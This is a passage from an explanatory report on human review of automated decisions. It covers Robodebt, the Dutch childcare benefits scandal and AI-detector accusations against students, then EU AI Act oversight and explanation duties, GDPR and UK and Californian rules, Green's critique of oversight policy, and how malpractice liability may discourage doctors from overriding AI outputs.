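Some people appealed, and tribunal members set aside their debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal's first-level decisions weren't published, so other claimants couldn't use them. When a claimant went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling.

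The government changed its position only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averages alone could not establish a debt. It settled a second court case and announced in November that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, or almost $2,000 each on average. Some of them may have owed something, because the refunds covered every debt based even partly on averaging, but the department had never established how much.

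### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authorities adopted a model in 2013 that scored applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated citizenship as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. The model also changed its own workings as it learned from experience.

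When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. The civil servants who used the model could examine a family's file, but they had no details of the information behind its score, so they were poorly placed to question why the family had been selected. If they had known that nationality had raised the score, they could have discounted it or objected. Instead, they knew only that the family was high-risk, which gave them a reason to keep looking until they found something. The authorities also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their fraud detection, which added to the pressure to find something.

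Parents learned there was a problem when their benefits stopped or when the authorities asked for more evidence. The authorities refused to tell parents who asked what was wrong or missing. Small mistakes, such as a missing signature on a childcare contract, could lead to accusations of fraud and a demand to repay large sums at once. Tens of thousands of people faced false accusations.

No individual appeal corrected the problems behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which became public in 2018. The Dutch data protection authority and a parliamentary committee published critical reports in 2020, and the government fell in January 2021.

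Amnesty International acknowledges that the model caused only part of the harm. The harsh repayment rules didn't depend on the score, so a family picked at random would have faced the same ruinous demand over a missing signature. The model affected which families were scrutinized, and because it used nationality, the burden fell more heavily on people without Dutch citizenship. Better explanations might have exposed this discrimination, but they wouldn't have made the repayment rules less severe.

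Other governments have continued to use risk profiling. Amnesty International (2026) lists systems for investigating benefit fraud in Denmark and for handling residence permit applications in France.

### Students accused of using AI

Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university calls these figures, which count referrals rather than false accusations, "substantially overstated". ACU says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, or around 1,500 if the total is right. The number of innocent students could be higher or lower, because some who cheated may have had their cases dismissed for lack of evidence and some who didn't cheat may have been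 penalised.

Many of the accusations involved an AI-writing detector made by Turnitin, whose plagiarism-detection software universities already used. The detector highlights passages it classes as AI-generated and displays a percentage. One paramedic student's essay scored 84%, meaning that the detector attributed 84% of the text it assessed to AI. A reader could easily mistake this for an 84% chance that he had cheated.

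Turnitin's *AI Writing Detection* explains that its AI score covers only long-form prose. If a 3,000-word assignment contained 1,000 words of lists and tables, a score of 84% would mean that 1,680 of the other 2,000 words were flagged as AI-written, or 56% of the assignment. Turnitin also warns that false positives are more common for scores between 1% and 20%. For documents above 20%, it put the false positive rate at less than 1%, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). At that rate, a university that received 50,000 essays written without AI could wrongly flag up to 500 of them. The share of all flags that were correct would depend on how many other students had used AI.

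Even a correct score doesn't prove misconduct. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* notes that a high score may reflect AI use that the student disclosed.

Australian Catholic University's *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases* told staff to treat the AI detector's score as an initial flag and never as the only evidence. The university says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the detector alone. But emails and documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicate that it regularly used the detector's report as its only evidence. When the paramedic student asked for more evidence, the university sent him a copy of his essay without the highlighting.

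The rule against relying on the score alone may also have been too easy to satisfy. Australian Catholic University's *General Academic Integrity matters* lists other possible signs of AI use, including correct grammar, fewer typing errors and better expression than usual for the student. A student who had worked hard on her writing would show all three. An AI detector also doesn't give staff a source to compare with the essay, as a plagiarism report does.

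ACU's lecturers could decide not to refer a student, and its investigators could dismiss a case, but they were short of time. One student waited ten weeks for a decision, and the university cited high volumes of referrals and too few staff. Madeleine, a nursing student, learned of the accusation against her by email during her final placement and waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she waited, which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Internal documents show that it had known of problems for more than a year.

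In January 2026, an American court ruled on a similar accusation in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Turnitin had scored an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student, at 100%. His parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both put the chance of AI writing at 0%. Adelphi University's integrity officer didn't consider those results, and the officer who had issued the finding against Newby also decided his appeal.

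Newby's professor expected the integrity office to review the file and reach its own decision. The office instead sent Newby a notice, without having done that review, saying that the professor had found him responsible. Judge Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The judge did not have to decide whether Newby had used AI, only whether the university had acted rationally and followed its own rules.

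British cases show how an AI detector might repeat its mistakes. In *AI and academic misconduct*, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes upholding a complaint by a student whose earlier essay the software had also flagged. The university had accepted that the student wrote the earlier essay without AI. The student argued that the detector was biased against their writing style. If so, a second flag adds little evidence, because the same style could have caused both. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another case, in which a student who wasn't a native English speaker told a panel that they had searched Google for synonyms. The panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. The ombudsman found that the university had never considered whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

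### What reviewers and claimants lacked

| Case | What reviewers lacked | What the person affected had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Knowledge of how the algorithm worked, and authority to change the hours | That the reduced hours wouldn't meet her needs |
| Robodebt | Any part in most decisions, and authority to stop the averaging | What she had earned each fortnight, up to five years earlier |
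| Netherlands | Knowledge of why the model had selected a family | That she was entitled to the benefit, without knowing what was in doubt |
| ACU | Time, and a way to verify the score | That she had written the work herself |

Training reviewers would have helped more in some cases than in others. An Arkansas nurse who understood the algorithm perfectly still couldn't have restored a patient's hours. Colleen Taylor understood what was wrong with Robodebt but could not stop it. In the Netherlands, knowing the reasons for a score might have made more difference, because officials did look into individual families. ACU's investigators needed more time to examine other evidence, such as drafts or an interview, because they could not have verified the score itself however long they had.

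In all four cases, the person affected had to disprove a result that the institution had not properly established. This was least defensible where the institution could get the evidence more easily than the person could, as in the Australian department's case. Universities have a better excuse, because the student may be the only one who has early drafts. But a student who kept no drafts hasn't necessarily used AI. Delay can also weaken a student's defence. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes an international student who said that a long wait before an oral examination had affected their memory of the work. The Office upheld the complaint.

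A right to appeal also protects people less than it appears to, because to use it they must receive the decision, understand it, obtain evidence and file in time. If 70% of the people who reach each step complete it, only 24% will complete all four (0.7⁴), and they may still lose. People who are ill, have moved house or struggle with online forms are likely to drop out more often.

A successful appeal can leave the underlying fault in place, as happened with Robodebt. If an agency treats each reversal as an isolated mistake, everyone else with the same problem has to win their own appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and that frontline staff have better ways to report problems. Either change could expose a fault without thousands of claimants each having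 to find it.

### Benefit agencies in 2026

American states are using AI more in benefit programmes. Axios reports that some use chatbots to answer questions about Medicaid eligibility. New Hampshire is using Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims, and Florida's legislators included an AI system for checking food assistance eligibility in the state's 2027 budget. Medicaid and food assistance will also have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in 2027, so agencies will have more to process.

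These uses carry different risks. Florida's system most resembles the four cases, because a mistake could directly affect whether someone gets food assistance. Mistakes by a chatbot that only answers questions may be harder to contest, even though it seems safer. If it wrongly tells someone that she isn't eligible, she may never apply, and then she has no decision to appeal and gets no notice explaining her rights.

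People can already lose benefits over small discrepancies between records, such as slightly different incomes reported on two applications. Robodebt treated discrepancies as evidence of debt, and an AI system that did the same could repeat that error, however sophisticated its model. Developers may also refuse to explain how their products work, saying that the information is proprietary. If an agency accepts this, its staff could be unable to explain a decision to the person affected or in court, as happened in Arkansas in 2016.

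Advocates told Axios that there was little evidence of safeguards. Amanda Renteria, who runs the nonprofit Code for America, recommends trying a system in small counties first and watching for sudden falls in the number of people found eligible. This could have revealed the cuts in Arkansas, where De Liban found that the state had not projected how large they would be. It would be less effective at revealing errors that cancel out, because wrongly rejecting 500 people and wrongly accepting 500 others would leave the total unchanged.

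### Errors that leave no record

We can't tell from four prominent failures how often automated decisions go wrong, or how often staff prevent harm. When a caseworker notices an absurd result and corrects it before sending a letter, no lawsuit or inquiry follows. Staff in Allegheny County compensated for many faulty risk scores, and the public knows this only because researchers later recalculated the scores. Other agencies may have had similar faults and equally alert staff. Court cases therefore make human review look worse than it is.

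They also leave out people whom review failed completely. Someone who pays a wrong debt without complaining doesn't appear in them, and neither does someone whose caseworker corrected the debt. In Arkansas, about 4,000 people lost hours, but only around 100 had approached Legal Aid within about a year. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* says that complaints about AI and misconduct remain few. This could mean that universities make few false accusations, that they correct most of them internally, or that students give up before they reach the ombudsman.

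The records are better at showing how a safeguard failed, because courts and inquiries can compel testimony and obtain internal documents. But they cover some failures more fully than others, since judges often rule on notice and procedure, as they did in Arkansas and New York, and may never examine whether the system was accurate. To estimate how many wrong decisions go unchallenged, an agency would have to take a random sample of unappealed cases and have new reviewers decide them from the original evidence, without seeing the first result.

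## Legal duties to train and oversee, and rights to explanation and review

The Arkansas claimants and the student at Adelphi University won because the institutions had broken procedural rules, so neither court had to decide whether the people checking the software were able to do it. Newer laws address this directly by requiring organisations to train reviewers, let them override outputs and explain decisions to the people affected. The most detailed is the EU's AI Act of 2024, which the EU amended in July 2026, before most of its rules on human oversight had taken effect.

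The Act divides these duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. The company that makes a bleed detector is a provider, and the hospital that runs it is a deployer.

### A weaker duty to train

Article 4 of the Act covers AI systems at every level of risk and has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, replaced this with a duty to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy. The new text adds that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

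According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. The preamble also describes AI literacy as a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. The European Commission and national governments must now help, for instance by publishing practical examples of how to comply.

The Commission had wanted to move the duty from companies to itself and national governments. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that organisations should stay responsible for their own staff's literacy. The final text leaves organisations with a duty, but a hospital could perhaps meet it with an optional online module that its radiologists never open, because inspectors no longer have a required level of knowledge to check against.

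The old duty was not a strong safeguard either. The Act never defined a "sufficient" level, and even a 20-hour course, which is more than most employers offer, did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following planted errors. The timing of the change may matter more than the wording, because the Act's stricter duty to train people who oversee high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the weakened Article 4 is the only general duty in the Act to train a caseworker or a radiologist.

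### Oversight of high-risk systems

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises it, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

This covers most of what a reviewer needs to know and be able to do, but the Act requires providers to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" (quoted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, 2025). Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a result separately only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It does not require a second person to check a caseworker's decision to stop someone's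 benefits.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is close to a legal duty to ensure that staff are ready to check and override outputs, but it doesn't mention time. The advisers in Polish job centres had the authority to change a category, but their workload was too heavy for them to use it. A regulator might treat a manageable workload as part of "support", but an employer could dispute that.

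*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The paper argues that the article misplaces the duty by requiring the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, when much of the bias comes from working conditions that the deployer controls. For example, a company that sells grading software can put a notice on the screen, but it can't give a teacher more time to mark 120 essays.

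Enforcement is also difficult. To prove that automation bias caused a reviewer's mistake, a regulator would usually have to know what the right decision was, and often nobody does. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards companies use to show compliance should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They also question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias itself, since awareness alone may not reduce it. The mixed results of the trials of warnings partly support this concern.

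Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions overreliance on AI outputs but not the opposite error of rejecting correct ones. The pathologists reading lung slides and the caseworkers using the better chatbots lost more accuracy by rejecting correct outputs than by accepting wrong ones. A provider could meet the Act's requirement to make reviewers aware of overreliance with a warning that makes reviewers like these less accurate.

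### Which uses, and from when

A system can become high-risk in two ways, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III. The two groups have different deadlines and give different rights to the people affected:

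| Use | Why it is high-risk | Articles 14 and 26 apply from | Must the deployer inform and explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology software | Medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency triage | Listed use (Annex III), and sometimes also a medical device | 2 December 2027 as a listed use; 2 August 2028 as a device | Yes |
| Grading | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
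| Eligibility for public benefits | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

The law firm Arthur Cox lists education and access to essential services among the Annex III areas. The education entry covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, so it includes grading. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that a triage tool that only ranks emergency patients is high-risk as a listed use, while one that also gives clinical guidance may also have to meet medical device rules. A hospital can't avoid the listed-use rules by having a clinician review each output.

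The last column of the table combines two rights. Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Article 86 also requires deployers to explain certain decisions on request. Neither right applies to a system that is high-risk only as a medical device, so a patient whose scan is misread by such a system has no right under these articles to learn that AI was involved. In Pew's survey, four in five Americans wanted to know when AI analyses a scan.

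The amended Act exempts systems already on the market before the relevant deadline unless their design changes significantly, so many systems will avoid the new duties for years. The exemption covers every copy of the same product, according to the preamble, so a company that sells one copy of a bleed detector in June 2028 can still sell the unchanged product to other hospitals in 2031. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes. A welfare office could therefore use its present risk model for almost four more years before Article 14 applied. The exemption also gives companies a reason to delay redesigning old products.

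The rules for radiology could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the Act's high-risk requirements from AI medical devices, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. Lawmakers kept medical devices fully within the Act in their May 2026 deal, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, now describes the revision of the medical device laws as the critical way to address its concerns. The July amendment also lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equivalent protection.

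The Act does not cover some harmful systems. Its definition of AI, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Robodebt followed a fixed rule that officials had written, so the same system in Europe would probably not count as AI, though data protection law would still apply.

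### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the right applies even when a human made the final decision. A pupil whose teacher confirmed a grade suggested by software could therefore ask what part the software played, if the grade's effects were significant enough.

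The right's start date is unclear. The July amendment postponed three sections of the Act, but Article 86 is in none of them and keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a listed system high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A benefits agency could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems until December 2027. A claimant could reply that lawmakers chose which provisions to delay and did not include Article 86. An agency with an older system could also cite the exemption.

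The right to an explanation under Article 86 doesn't include a right to a new decision or a second reviewer, so a claimant who learns that the agency used the wrong income still has to appeal under national law.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The word "solely" is a weakness, because an organisation might avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

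In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The case involved a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. Without the ruling, she could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender would not usually know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

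By the same reasoning, Article 22 may still apply if a welfare agency has a caseworker make the decision after seeing the score. The hard part would be proving how strongly the caseworker relied on the score.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what people can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

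Such an explanation could show a family that an agency gave it a risk score of 18, and that the score would have been 11 without the father's criminal conviction. If the conviction was actually a cousin's, the family would know what to challenge. But the ruling concerned decisions that count as automated. Where a caseworker seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the family may have to rely on Article 86 and its ordinary right to see the data held about it.

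### Meaningful review in Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rule on automated decisions in Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involved no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

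Failing the test now has milder consequences than before. An organisation may use most personal data to make significant decisions automatically, as long as it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

Regulators had already tried to distinguish real review from a formality. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes earlier British guidance that a decision doesn't escape the rules just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. He also found guidance suggesting that if reviewers agree with a system too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. That test could do harm, because a careful reviewer of an accurate system will also agree with it nearly every time. An organisation that needed more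 overrides to satisfy a regulator would be encouraging its staff to override correct outputs. Where an organisation can safely plant errors, checking whether reviewers catch them would give a regulator better evidence of real review.

Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own medical history.

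The law doesn't require the same review before an approval, so insurers can concentrate their doctors' time on the decisions most likely to hurt patients. But the law sets no minimum time for a review. A doctor with an hour to review 60 proposed denials could sign them all, but would have only one minute for each, which is too short to read most medical records.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

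Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when agencies obey them. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents about government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions that are solely automated, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement. None of the 41 required agencies to test whether their staff could work effectively with an algorithm before adopting it.

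Green's argument starts with an agency that wants to use an algorithm with known flaws. The law lets it do so if a person can override the results. But most of the research he surveys suggests that people are bad at telling which results to override, so the flaws go on causing harm. The agency can cite the reviewer as a reason not to worry about them. When something goes wrong, the agency's leaders can blame the reviewer for a choice that the leaders and the supplier made.

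He gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators and said facial recognition had not failed, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%.

Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing if they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score never changes a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it sometimes does, the court's doubts about its accuracy still matter.

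Better reviewers would not fully answer his objections. He argues that some tools would be unjust even if they were accurate, and a capable reviewer would make it harder for critics to get those tools withdrawn.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, and some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the decision would depend on how much discretion the task needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved:

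| | Task needs little discretion | Task needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Algorithm decides, with little or no human involvement | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows it helps | People decide without the algorithm |

The research would include experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it.

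This process might have stopped Robodebt, since government lawyers had doubts about averaging from the start. But officials kept averaging out of a Cabinet proposal, and they could have kept it out of a public report too.

Green's evidence arguably doesn't justify giving up on reviewers. Much of it comes from laypeople and American judges, and he acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County caught many errors. Later research is mixed, and clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven medical studies with full counts. This is better than we would expect from his argument, but there is still little evidence to support a law that assumes reviewers will help.

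Another reply is that the law could require the conditions that make oversight effective, such as the four that Sterz and colleagues set out. Green accepts that better training and design might help but doubts they can fully solve the problem, and cites Bainbridge's point about asking people to monitor machines that outperform them.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies and some other deployers to assess how a system on the Act's high-risk list will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe their oversight measures. It doesn't require them to show that the measures work or to seek public approval. The July amendment delayed Article 27 along with Articles 14 and 26.

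Testing before use has limits too. An agency that had seen only the eye-tracking experiment with British screening readers, and not the Swedish trial, might have rejected a useful tool. Green's claim about false reassurance is even harder to test. His examples show officials citing human review to defend a tool, but they can't show whether those officials would have dropped the tool without that defence.

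### Blame for disagreeing with AI

Reviewers with full legal authority to override an AI may still hesitate if a lawsuit could follow. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in March 2026, reports an experiment on how 282 potential jurors would judge a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. They read about a 50-year-old patient with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, suffered irreversible brain damage and sued.

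Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The rest read that the radiologist had interpreted the scan twice, first without the AI and then with it. In the single-reading group, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) judged that the radiologist had not met the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-reading group. The counts imply a difference of about 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33.

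The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants seem to have given credit for forming an independent opinion. However, they were not a real jury and judged a short written case. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* points out that reading twice takes longer. The researchers expect it to reduce automation bias but didn't measure accuracy, so its benefit to patients is less certain than its benefit to the defendant.

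An earlier experiment by the same group, described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, found that people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect. Local accuracy figures could therefore help a radiologist judge an AI flag and, if she rejects it, explain her decision to a jury.

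The same pressure exists outside radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 2,808 people about a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

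The ratings are easiest to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laypeople | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German laypeople | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

All three groups rated the same treatment more reasonable when the AI had agreed with it, although two of the six differences could easily be due to chance. The effect was moderate, and even the lowest ratings were above the middle of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not stop doctors from using AI. The results also suggest that a doctor who overrides the AI takes on some extra legal risk, even when she gives standard care.

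### How liability could discourage overrides

A doctor who correctly overrides a wrong output usually prevents the harm that would have led to a lawsuit, so no court credits her for it. If she overrides a correct output and the patient is harmed, the output becomes evidence against her. If she accepts a wrong output, she can cite it in her defense.

Let *p* be the chance that the output is wrong, given everything the doctor can see. Let *b* be the chance that a jury would blame her after a harmful override, and *c* the chance that it would blame her after she accepted a harmful output. If either mistake would do the patient equal harm, she should override whenever *p* is above 50%. But overriding is legally safer for her only if

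*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose *b* is 75%, as after the single reading, and *c* is 40%, an invented figure. The doctor is then legally safer accepting the output unless she is at least 65% sure that it is wrong. If *b* is 53%, as after the double reading, the threshold falls to 57%. When she is more than 50% sure that the output is wrong but still below the threshold, overriding it is best for the patient but exposes her to more blame than accepting it.

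*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It also notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images. Such records may add to the pressure on radiologists to agree with the AI, as they seemed to in the chest X-ray experiment with invented AI results. But a hospital that deleted the records to protect its staff would lose the evidence needed to measure how often the software and its radiologists are wrong.

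In a European survey cited in the same article, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Sharing might be fairer when the software caused the mistake, but it could also discourage doctors from overriding the software. If sharing halved a doctor's chance of blame for accepting a harmful output, from 40% to 20%, the threshold for overriding after a single reading would rise from 65% to 79%. To avoid this, a law that shifted blame for wrong outputs to manufacturers would also have to protect doctors who had good reasons for overriding correct outputs.
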